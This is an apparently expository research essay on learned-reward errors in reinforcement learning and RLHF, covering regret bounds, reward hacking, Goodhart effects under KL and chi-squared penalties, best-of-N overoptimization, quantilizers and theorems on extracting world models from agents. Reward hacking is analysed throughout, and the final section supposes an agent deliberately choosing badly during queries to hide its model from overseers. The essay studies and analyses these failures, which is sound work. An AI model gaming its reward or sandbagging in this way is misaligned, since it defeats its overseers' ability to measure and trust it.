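An agent that shuts down on request can still do harm while it runs if it pursues the wrong goal. Maximizing a true measure of what we want is the right goal by definition, but for most tasks nobody can write that measure down, so developers train a model to estimate it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method for language models, people compare pairs of responses and a reward model learns to predict their preferences. Developers then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. This works well enough to be useful. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites a 2022 result in which human raters preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to a 175-billion-parameter model that was not.

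A learned reward always contains some error. The damage from that error is the agent's regret, which is how much less value the agent achieves under the true reward than the best available policy would.

### Errors with a limit at every step

Suppose that the learned reward is within ε of the true reward at every step the agent could take, and that the agent discounts later rewards by a factor of γ per step. Over a whole run, the errors add up to at most

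ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ),

so the learned reward misjudges the value of any policy by no more than that. Choosing the highest estimate loses at most twice the largest error in the estimates, so

regret ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ).

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the agent loses at most 2. If the true reward lies between 0 and 1 at each step, a run can earn at most 100, so the loss is at most 2% of that maximum. This guarantee is graceful, and the bound can't be improved much. Suppose an agent chooses between two permanent jobs worth 0.5 and 0.519 per step. If it overrates the worse job by 0.01 and underrates the better one by 0.01, it picks the worse one and loses 1.9.

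*RLAF* (2025) proves a similar bound for a learned reward that needs to be accurate, with high probability, only along the paths that the optimized policy and the best policy take. A separate term in the bound covers rare outliers. The proof is sound, but developers usually measure a reward model's accuracy before they optimize against it, when they don't yet know which paths the optimized policy will take.

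### Improvements that make things worse

Even a very accurate learned reward can rank some pairs of policies in the wrong order. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions "hackable" if they rank any two policies in opposite orders. If a learned reward and the true reward are unhackable, switching to a policy that scores higher on the learned reward never lowers the score on the true reward.

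They illustrate this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each truly worth 1 point. If its reward counts only the attic, the robot wrongly prefers cleaning the attic to cleaning the other two rooms. If its reward counts the attic and the bedroom, it can make such a mistake only if it can act at random. Cleaning the attic alone earns 1 point under either reward. Always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the bedroom half the time is truly worth 1.5 points on average, but earns only 0.5 under the robot's reward (own calculation). The two rewards are then hackable, because the robot's reward favors the option that is truly worth less.

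Skalse and colleagues prove that when the agent can use any random policy, two rewards that are not constant are hackable unless they rank all policies identically. The proof is short if the agent can pick a policy at random at the start of a run and follow it throughout. It compares every other policy with mixtures of two policies, one that is best by both rewards and one that is worst by both. Each policy has the same true reward as some mixture of the two, and the same learned reward as some mixture, possibly a different one. If the mixtures differ, a mixture halfway between them beats the policy by one reward and loses to it by the other, so the rewards are hackable. If the rewards are unhackable, the mixtures must therefore be the same for every policy, which means that both rewards rank all policies identically.

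Considering only policies that are nearly optimal by the learned reward, or only policies that are almost deterministic, doesn't help. A guarantee that relies on perfect agreement about rankings therefore fails if an error changes the ranking even slightly, because the learned reward is then wrong about at least one pair of policies.

The loss from such a mistake can still be small. If the learned reward is within ε of the true reward at every step, any two policies it ranks wrongly differ in true value by less than 2ε/(1 − γ) (own derivation). Skalse and colleagues suggest a relaxed definition that would ignore wrong rankings when the difference in value is below some threshold. They say their own definition is arguably too strict, partly because it counts behavior an agent is unlikely to discover, such as a dishwashing robot solving climate change. They also stress that hackable rewards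 don't always lead to hacking, although they cite experiments with hand-built rewards in which it occurred in five of nine settings.

For any finite set of policies that don't all behave alike, some reward that differs from the true one can still safely replace it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) considers the smallest useful set, which contains the policy that is optimal for the repaired reward and a trusted reference policy, and proves that the repaired reward is unhackable relative to these two. This means the optimal policy can't score higher than the reference on the repaired reward but lower on the true one, which a developer needs to know before replacing the reference policy.

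### One error in a million

The regret bound requires a limit on the error at every step, but tests of a reward model usually measure the average error. Suppose a learned reward is perfect except in one state, which occurs once in a million training steps. The state's true reward is 0, but its learned reward is 1,000. The average error is then only 0.001. Someone who mistakenly used 0.001 as ε, with γ = 0.99, would conclude that regret can't exceed 0.2.

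If the best ordinary policy earns 0.9 per step, it earns 90 over a run. An agent that can enter the glitch state and stay there expects a learned reward of about 100,000 but gets a true reward of zero. It would go almost 700 steps without reward to reach that state (own calculation).

Developers could clip the learned reward so that it never exceeds 1. The agent would then go no more than about ten steps out of its way to reach the glitch state. Clipping also cuts the average error a thousandfold, to one in a million, but an agent that starts near the glitch state still prefers 1 per step to 0.9 and still loses 90.

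In general, a learned reward's average error can grow by the same factor as the agent can increase its visits to the places where the reward is wrong. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) proves that regret is at most 2K/(1 − γ) times the average distance between two suitably standardized rewards, where K limits how many times more often a policy can make a given move than that move appears in the test data. If the test data cover all moves evenly, K is at most the number of actions times the square of the number of states. For a grid with 100 cells and four actions, that is 40,000. An average distance of 0.001 then gives a bound of 8,000 when γ = 0.99, which is useless if no run can earn more than 100.

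Whether this guarantee is graceful or knife-edge depends on whether developers know how rarely each step appears in the test data (own derivation). If every possible step appears with at least some fixed frequency p, no error exceeds the average error divided by p, so regret shrinks to zero with the average error. The tolerance may be tiny. With p at one in a million and γ = 0.99, keeping regret below 1 requires an average error below 0.000000005. If developers know only the average error, the guarantee is knife-edge, because any average above zero, however small, is consistent with a glitch in some sufficiently rare state, where the agent can lose 90. Nayebi's theorems avoid this problem by assuming a limit on the worst error.

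*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, lists this amplification among the field's most important open problems. More data of the same kind helps with only part of the problem. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) separates the error from using a finite sample of prompts, which falls in proportion to 1/√n for n prompts, from the error caused by a shift between the reward model's training data and the responses it later judges. If human feedback is unreliable in one case in a thousand, only about one in a thousand randomly chosen questions concerns such a case. *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) analyzes an idealized tool that flags these cases, which would let a developer collect data on them.

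### Picking the best of many responses

The amplification is simple to compute for a language model that uses best-of-N sampling, which generates N responses and returns the one with the highest learned reward. Suppose that one response in 10,000 is worthless but gets a perfect score of 1, and that the reward model scores all others correctly and below 1. The root-mean-square error is then 0.01. A worthless response is returned whenever the model generates one, which happens 1% of the time with 100 responses and 63% of the time with 10,000.

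If a reward model has root-mean-square error ε on the base model's responses, it overestimates the true reward of the response Best-of-N picks by at most √N × ε on average (own derivation), because Best-of-N makes no response more than N times as likely as it was under the base model. With ε = 0.01, this limit is 0.1 for 100 responses and 1 for 10,000. The benefit of a larger N grows far more slowly. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows that if true quality follows a normal distribution, even a perfect judge gains at most √(2 log N) standard deviations. The actual gain is about 2.5 standard deviations for 100 responses and 3.9 for 10,000, so going from 100 to 10,000 raises the possible gain by about half while the limit on the error rises tenfold.

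No cleverer way of choosing can remove the problem entirely. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure how well the base model "covers" a better policy by a number C, the average factor by which the better policy raises the probability of the responses it gives. They prove that for any selection method, there are cases with regret of at least

¼ × √(C ε²),

however much computation the method uses. If the better policy always gives one excellent response that the base model produces one time in 10,000, C is 10,000. A root-mean-square error of 0.01 can then make a regret of 0.25 unavoidable, on a scale where the best response may be worth as little as 1.

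Huang and colleagues also prove that Best-of-N gets worse once N passes a critical size. In one experiment with grade-school math problems, accuracy rose and then fell as N grew, while the learned reward kept rising. Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, penalizes large departures from the base model's probabilities. They prove that it matches the best achievable regret up to constant factors and doesn't deteriorate as N grows. *From Curiosity to Caution* also proves that a properly tuned pessimistic rule beats Best-of-N in its normally distributed model.

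### Why a KL penalty may not help

In RLHF, developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained model and the base model. This divergence is the average, over the trained model's responses, of the logarithm of the trained model's probability divided by the base model's. Developers hope that keeping the trained model close to the base model will keep its responses among those the reward model scores accurately.

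Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this hope fails if the reward has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values become rare more slowly than exponentially. For example, suppose the reward error exceeds t with probability 1/t³ under the base model. A policy can then raise the average reward by about 10 or more by producing errors above t in a fraction 10/t of its responses and otherwise behaving like the base model. The table shows how far such a policy departs from the base model in KL divergence and chi-squared divergence. Chi-squared divergence is the average, over the base model's responses, of the squared ratio of the policy's probability to the base model's, minus 1. The last column shows the KL divergence if the errors followed a standard normal distribution instead (own calculations).

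| Error threshold t | Share of responses above t | KL, heavy tail | Chi-squared, heavy tail | KL, normal errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 10,000 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 100,000 | 5,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 100,000,000 | 5,000,000 |

When the reward's error has a heavy tail, a policy can get the same reward from rarer and more extreme errors, and its KL divergence from the base model then shrinks towards zero. If true value has a light tail, the policy's true value also approaches the base model's. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. It is catastrophic in that optimization achieves nothing, though the model doesn't become much worse than it was. They don't claim that training will find these policies, and think it more likely that the reward and the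 divergence will both grow.

If errors have a light tail and are independent of true value, the result reverses. As developers weaken the penalty, the true value of the optimal policy rises without limit, provided that the base model's true value has no upper limit. This can fail if the errors depend on true value. In one counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, true value follows a standard normal distribution. The reward model's errors have a variance of 4 on mediocre responses, defined as those with a true value between −1 and 1, and it makes no errors on the rest. A very high score then almost always comes from a mediocre response. Kwa and colleagues state that the average true value tends to 0 as the required score rises. It appears to tend to 1 instead, because the best mediocre responses are the most likely to score very high (own calculation), but either way it stops improving.

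Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption. Let the true goal and the error be jointly normal with mean zero, variances a and b, and covariance c. Among outcomes that score above a high threshold m, the average of the true goal is about

m × (a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

They assume that a exceeds b, so the goal rises along with the score. If a = 1, b = 0.25 and c = 0, the average is 0.8m. Without this assumption, the formula can turn negative, which happens when c is below −a. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the average is −0.25m, so harder selection makes the outcome worse without limit even though every tail is light (own calculation). In this model, harder selection improves the outcome only if the goal and the score are positively correlated.

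In their heavy-tailed example, the largest errors occur where the true goal's value is small, and selecting for high scores drives that value to zero, its minimum. The value falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. The heaviness of the tail therefore doesn't fully measure the danger, because the relation between error and true value can matter as much.

Kwa and colleagues also tested whether real reward models have heavy tails. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each of two open reward models, and used one of these, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 responses from a chat model. Most of the distributions looked light-tailed, and one was ambiguous. They then searched for sequences that Starling overrates. A policy that output the best of these 1% of the time would raise the average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of 13.35. This is reassuring about Starling, but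 they could search only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences. The results also don't explain a 2023 finding by Gao, Schulman and Hilton that heavy optimization against small reward models lowers true value. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in those models depended on true value.

### Penalties that notice rare extremes

The chi-squared column in the table grows where the KL column shrinks, so a chi-squared penalty would stop the policies that a KL penalty misses. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes such a penalty on how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there. It assumes that the learned reward and the true reward have a correlation of r under a reference policy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives the strength of the penalty as the learned reward's standard deviation times √(1 − r²), so the penalty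 is heavier when the learned reward is less correlated with the true one.

The guarantee follows from splitting the learned reward into a part that tracks the true reward and an unrelated remainder (own derivation). In standard deviations, with χ² for the chi-squared divergence,

true gain ≥ (learned gain − √(1 − r²) × √χ²) / r.

With r = 0.9, a policy that gains 2 by the learned reward at a divergence of 9 must gain at least 0.77 by the true reward. If the divergence is 25 instead, the formula doesn't guarantee any true gain. In the experiments in *Correlated Proxies*, penalties on visits to states and actions led to better true performance in every environment than penalties on the choice of action alone. Chi-squared penalties often did better than KL penalties.

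A chi-squared penalty can also fail (own derivation). If errors exceed t with probability 1/t^1.5 instead of 1/t³, their variance is infinite, and the chi-squared divergence of the policies in the table shrinks towards zero as t grows. The bound above doesn't apply then, because it assumes a finite standard deviation.

### Quantilizers

A quantilizer limits optimization more strictly, by capping how much more likely any action can become than it is under a base distribution, such as the actions a human might take. In Jessica Taylor's design, announced in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the agent ranks the actions in this distribution by its learned reward, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one at random in proportion to its base probability. With q = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximizer restricted to actions in that distribution.

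Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out the guarantee. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as in the base distribution. If every action does some harm h(a) that is zero or more, then

expected harm under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under the base distribution.

If the base distribution has an expected harm of 0.001, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has an expected harm of at most 0.1. It reaches that limit only if all the harmful actions rank in the top 1%. A maximizer might choose a harmful action every time. Dodis and Yu's bound for flawed cryptographic keys uses the same argument.

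The cap also works against heavy tails of any kind. The last policy in the table raised the probability of an error above a million from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁵, but a quantilizer with q = 0.01 can raise it to at most 10⁻¹⁶.

The agent gives up performance in return. If the learned reward follows a normal distribution over the base actions, the trade-off looks like this (own calculations):

| Fraction q | Average learned reward, in standard deviations above the base average | Limit on expected harm |
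|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 0.1 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 1 |

Each row multiplies the possible harm by ten but adds less reward than the previous row did. Taylor proved that no other strategy with the same limit on harm scores higher on the learned reward. Best-of-100, which also makes no action more than 100 times as likely, averages 2.51 here, compared with 2.67 for the quantilizer. *Explained simply quantilizers* includes the view that this optimality theorem is the important part of the work on quantilizers. On that view, quantilizing makes sense when developers can specify a safe policy but know almost nothing about the possible harms, except that they are never negative.

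Carey extends the guarantee to cases where actions may also have hidden benefits of up to c each. If the base distribution's average hidden loss, after subtracting benefits, is at most k, then the quantilizer's is at most k/q + c(1 − q)/q. With k = 0.001, q = 0.01 and c = 0.1, allowing for benefits raises the limit from 0.1 to 10, because small benefits from most of the base actions can offset serious harm from a few in the average. If the benefits have no upper limit, only pure imitation has a guarantee.

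The guarantee also depends on the base distribution being safe. If its expected harm is 0.02 instead of 0.001, the limit at q = 0.01 is 2. *Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where a trusted distribution would come from and how to estimate its expected harm. It also says operators would be tempted to keep lowering q, because performance seems to improve until the system fails, possibly without warning.

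Carey tested quantilizers in three simple games, with human demonstrations as the base distribution. The quantilizers beat agents that maximized a flawed reward in all three games. But they clearly beat plain imitation only in a walking game, with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. One of those two was pinball, the only game to which the guarantee applied. With 380 pinball demonstrations, the top 1% is only about four games, so a small q leaves little to learn from.

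Repeated decisions weaken the limit, much as repeated signatures do for ECDSA. An agent that quantilizes ten decisions with q = 0.01 can make a harmful sequence up to 10²⁰ times as likely. If the harm of each decision doesn't depend on the others, the harms only add up, so ten decisions with a limit of 0.1 each have a total limit of 1 (own calculation). *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* uses a similar assumption to extend quantilizers to long tasks, and shows that an efficient algorithm can compute the policy.

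*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) instead has the agent choose at random among states that appear to have a high reward. If 1,000 states appear to give a reward of at least 0.8 per step and 50 of those readings are false, an agent that spreads its time evenly over them earns an average true reward of at least 0.76 per step. An agent that maximizes observed reward could settle in one of the 50 and earn no true reward. The bound is weaker where an agent can't remain in the states it chooses.

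*Embedded Agency* also objects that a quantilizer has no particular reason to build other quantilizers. It might hand its task to a maximizer, which would optimize without limit. MIRI answers that the agent will rarely do this if building a maximizer is a bizarre action under the base distribution. With q = 0.01, this answer works only if the people or programs that supply the base distribution would delegate to a maximizer much less than 1% of the time.

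## Theorems about nearly optimal agents

Quantilizers keep errors from doing much damage by limiting how hard an agent optimizes. Some theorems about agents need no such limit because their conclusions already allow for error. They assume an agent is competent but imperfect and show how much it must have learned about its environment.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove the best-known of these results in *General agents contain world models*, which the conference proceedings list as *General agents need world models*. They show that any agent that can achieve a wide range of goals with many steps must have learned a world model, which here means an estimate of how likely each action is to lead to each outcome. Some AI researchers had hoped that agents could become good at many tasks without the difficult work of learning one.

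### Reading probabilities from choices

The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees which one it is in. An action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability p, and the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. A goal is a list of subgoals to achieve in order, or a choice between several such lists, and its depth is the length of the longest list. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the highest possible, where δ is its failure rate. If the best agent would achieve some goal half the time, an agent with δ = 0.4 must achieve it at least 30% of the time.

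Suppose that pulling a lever releases a ball with probability 0.3, and a tester wants to learn this probability from the agent's behavior. The tester sets a goal that the agent can meet either by pressing a red button and then getting at most k balls from 100 pulls, or by pressing a blue button and then getting more than k. The agent's first action commits it to one option. The tester sets this goal for every k from 0 to 99 and notes where the agent switches from blue to red. A perfect agent switches at k = 30, the median number of balls, so the tester estimates the probability as 30/100.

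An agent with δ = 0.4 can pick the less likely option only if that option is at least 0.6 times as likely as the other (own calculations).

| k | Chance of at most k balls | Chance of more than k | Buttons the agent may press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 0.296 | 0.704 | blue |
| 28 | 0.377 | 0.623 | either |
| 29 | 0.462 | 0.538 | either |
| 30 | 0.549 | 0.451 | either |
| 31 | 0.633 | 0.367 | red |

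Only three of the hundred answers are in doubt. Whatever the agent does on those three, the tester's estimate is between 0.28 and 0.31.

The theorem therefore tolerates error. A small error can still flip the agent's choice between nearly equal options, as it can for an agent that is nearly indifferent to shutdown, but here a flip changes the estimate by only 0.01. Getting a clear choice wrong, such as the one at k = 10, would change the estimate much more, but an agent that did so would exceed its permitted failure rate. The tolerance also depends on the conclusion being a number. If the conclusion were that the agent knows whether p is at least 0.3, a flip at k = 29 could make it false.

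### The error bound

For any failure rate below 1, the estimate p̂ satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Each pull of the lever takes two subgoals, one for reaching and pulling it and one for the outcome. With the first button press, 100 pulls make a goal of depth 201. For p = 0.3 and δ = 0.4, the bound is √(0.42/(200 × 0.6)), or 0.059. The actual error in the example is at most 0.02, so the bound is about three times as large as it needs to be. Other depths and failure rates give these bounds for p = 0.3 (own calculations):

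| Depth | δ = 0 | δ = 0.4 | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0.145 | 0.187 | 0.458 | none |
| 201 | 0.046 | 0.059 | 0.145 | 0.458 |
| 20,001 | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.014 | 0.046 |

Even a perfect agent leaves some error at a fixed depth, because the tester can only ask about whole numbers of balls. The additional error from imperfection shrinks to zero as δ does, so the guarantee weakens gradually. Greater depth also makes up for a high failure rate. An agent that achieves only 1% of the best possible success rate on every goal of depth 20,001 must still have learned p to within 0.05.

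The bound is much weaker for rare events, relative to their probability. If the lever jams with probability 0.001, a perfect agent at depth 201 is only guaranteed to know that probability to within about 0.003, which is three times its value. Guaranteeing an error below a tenth of the true value would take a depth of about 200,000 (own calculation). Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an imperfect agent, or one with a limited horizon, need not learn some unlikely transitions. Those transitions may be the important ones in safety work.

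At a depth of 1, the formula divides by zero and gives no bound. Richens and colleagues prove that no other method would do better for an agent whose goals depend only on the state immediately after its first action. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to reach the goal, but not how likely. If it presses the red button to open a door, the tester learns only that red works at least as well as blue. Both buttons might open the door 1% of the time, or 99%. If all actions have identical effects, every choice is optimal, so any behavior is consistent with any value of p.

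### Agents that fail completely at some goals

Richens and colleagues tested recovery in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 random steps, with ten agents for each amount of training, and queried them with goals of depth 10 to 600. At every depth and for every amount of training, the agents had a failure rate of 1 on some goals, in which case the theorem guarantees nothing. The recovered probabilities were still fairly accurate on average.

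| Training steps | Mean error, depth 10 | Mean error, depth 50 | Mean error, depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Total failure and accurate recovery can coexist because the experiment used simpler goals than the theorem. In the lever example, the agent chooses between a run of 100 pulls that release no ball and a run of k pulls that each release one. The two runs are about equally likely near k = 30. An agent that believes p is 0.31 instead of 0.30 switches at k = 32, so at k = 31 it picks the option that is five times less likely. With 300 empty pulls, the same small error leads it to pick an option about 1,600 times less likely, which is a failure rate of 99.9%. The tester can still infer from the switching point that the agent puts p at about 0.31 (own calculations).

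Beyond a depth of about 50, making the goals harder barely improved the estimates, but more training did improve them. I think most of the remaining error was in what the agents had learned. After 10,000 steps, an agent has seen each action in each state about 100 times. Estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 observations gives an average error of about 0.032 (my calculation), close to the 0.031 the researchers measured. Richens and colleagues point out that if an agent is nearly optimal according to its own beliefs rather than the true probabilities, the procedure recovers those beliefs with the same error bound.

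The agents in this experiment planned with an explicit model they had built from their training data. The test therefore shows that the procedure can find a model when the agent has one, even if the theorem's assumption fails. It doesn't show that an agent trained without an explicit model would have a model at all.

### Adapting to a changed environment

An earlier theorem, from Richens and Everitt's *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), assumes a different kind of competence. It concerns an agent that makes one decision and can adapt when somebody changes the environment. The agent knows what the change is but can't practice under the new conditions. If it decides optimally after every change in a large class, its decisions reveal the complete causal model of everything that affects its payoff, including which variables influence which and how strongly.

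Suppose an agent earns 1 point for correctly forecasting whether it will rain, and the probability of rain is 0.3. A tester announces that a machine will make it rain with probability w and otherwise leave the weather unchanged, so the total chance of rain is 0.3 + 0.7w. A perfect agent switches its forecast from dry to rain when this chance reaches 0.5, at w = 0.286, and the tester can calculate the original 0.3 from that value of w. If the agent's regret can be as high as 0.02, it may switch when the total chance is anywhere from 0.49 to 0.51, so the tester's estimate is between 0.286 and 0.314. With a regret of up to 0.2, the estimate is between 0.125 and 0.417 (own calculations).

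Richens and Everitt prove that this pattern is general. The error in the recovered probabilities is zero when regret is zero and grows in proportion to regret while regret is small. They also prove a converse, that a causal model with small errors is enough to find decisions with proportionally small regret.

The map of which variables influence which degrades less smoothly. If cloud seeding raises the chance of rain from 0.30 to 0.31, the tester can't tell whether seeding does anything when the agent's regret is 0.02. The regret would have to be below about 0.007 (own calculation). The amount of regret that still allows the complete map to be recovered therefore depends on the map's weakest link, just as the amount tolerable for a choice depends on the gap between the options. Since links can be arbitrarily weak, no single level of regret is low enough for every environment.

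The theorem also has exceptions. For example, if a variable affects how widely the payoff varies but not its average, the agent's choices carry no information about that variable. These exceptions require an exact coincidence, so the theorem holds for "almost all" environments in the mathematical sense. But in an environment close to an exception, the theorem requires the agent's regret to be very small (own derivation), so "almost all" is less reassuring for imperfect agents than for perfect ones.

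Richens and Everitt assume that the agent's decision doesn't influence the environment, which excludes most robots and software agents. They expected that this restriction could be lifted, and *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) credits Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) with extending the result to sequences of decisions.

### Weaker assumptions

The 2025 theorem assumes that an agent always makes the same choice in the same situation. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes this assumption but requires a failure rate below one half. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between the red and blue buttons gets at least half the best possible success rate on every question while knowing nothing about the lever. At δ = 0.4 and 100 pulls, the bound for p = 0.3 rises from 0.059 under the 2025 theorem to 0.109. At δ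 = 0.49 it is 0.165, and at δ = 0.5 there is no bound (own calculations). The 2025 theorem can therefore allow a failure rate of 0.99 only because it assumes that the agent never chooses at random.

Cifuentes also simplifies the goals. The goal "at most 30 balls from 100 pulls" is formally a choice between an enormous number of outcome sequences. He shows that goals with only two sequences, much like the long runs in the experiment, are enough, and that the error then shrinks faster with depth. But an agent's competence is harder to check on these simpler goals. A run of 100 empty pulls has a probability of about 3 in 10¹⁶ (own calculation), so nobody could measure an agent's success rate by watching it try. Richens and colleagues could calculate the failure rates only because they had generated the environment themselves.

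Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, objects that the earlier theorems require competence on every goal, and instead limits the average failure rate. He treats each question as a bet. An agent that takes the wrong side of a 60–40 bet wins with probability 0.4 instead of 0.6, a failure rate of one third. If its average failure rate is 0.01, then at most 3% of all its bets can be on the wrong side of odds of 60–40 or clearer. If every bet were 51–49, it could be wrong on a quarter of them, but those mistakes would barely affect the estimate.

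In the original theorem, greater depth eventually removes all the error, whatever the failure rate. Under the weaker assumption in Nayebi's version, with an average failure rate of 0.01, the bound on the average error never falls below about 0.01, however great the depth (own calculation). This limit is unavoidable because an agent could know 99% of the transitions perfectly and nothing about the rest.

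Both follow-ups cover agents that can't see the whole state, a case that Richens and colleagues left open. Cifuentes proves that the recovery still works, even if every state looks the same to the agent. He finds this counterintuitive and explains that the goals still refer to the true states, so the agent may achieve one without realizing it. After its first choice, it can do as well as possible on these goals by moving at random. He expects the result might fail if success counted for less the longer it took, and he shows that it does fail in some cases if the goals refer only to what the agent observes.

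Nayebi uses goals of that second kind and proves that simple bets can't reveal the probabilities, because a perfect agent makes the same bet at 60% as at 90%. Asking the agent whether an event is more likely than winning a lottery with known odds does reveal them. With ten different lotteries and an average failure rate of 0.01, the root-mean-square error is at most 0.15. For large numbers of lotteries, the bound shrinks with the square root of the failure rate, so halving the bound requires cutting the failure rate to a quarter.

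Another objection, raised in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, is that both world-model theorems describe an agent that is told its goal or how its environment has changed, and the tester recovers the model by varying what the agent is told. An agent that has to infer its situation from experience would hold the relevant knowledge in its memory, so a theorem about it would have to describe that memory.

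### Knowledge without safety

Richens and colleagues suggest that their result could help with safety. Several proposals for checking an AI's plans need an accurate model of the environment, which people may not have. If a capable agent has learned one, its overseers could extract it, and more capable agents would yield more accurate models.

Extraction relies on the agent's choices reflecting what it knows. If the agent deliberately chose badly during the queries, it would violate the competence assumption, and the tester would recover a wrong model. The theorem offers no way to detect this error. Occasional random mistakes matter much less, since the tester can repeat questions and look for a consistent switching point.

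We also can't tell from an accurate model what the agent will use it for. Suppose that opening a valve in a chemical plant causes a leak 30% of the time. Knowing this helps both an agent that wants to prevent leaks and one that wants to cause them, and both could pass every test in the theorem. Richens and colleagues claim only that the agent's policy contains a world model, not that the agent plans with it.

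The assumption of wide competence also limits which systems the theorems cover. A coding assistant may be excellent at fixing software but hopeless at most other goals that someone could define on the same computer. Its skill doesn't guarantee that it knows about the files and processes it never has to deal with.
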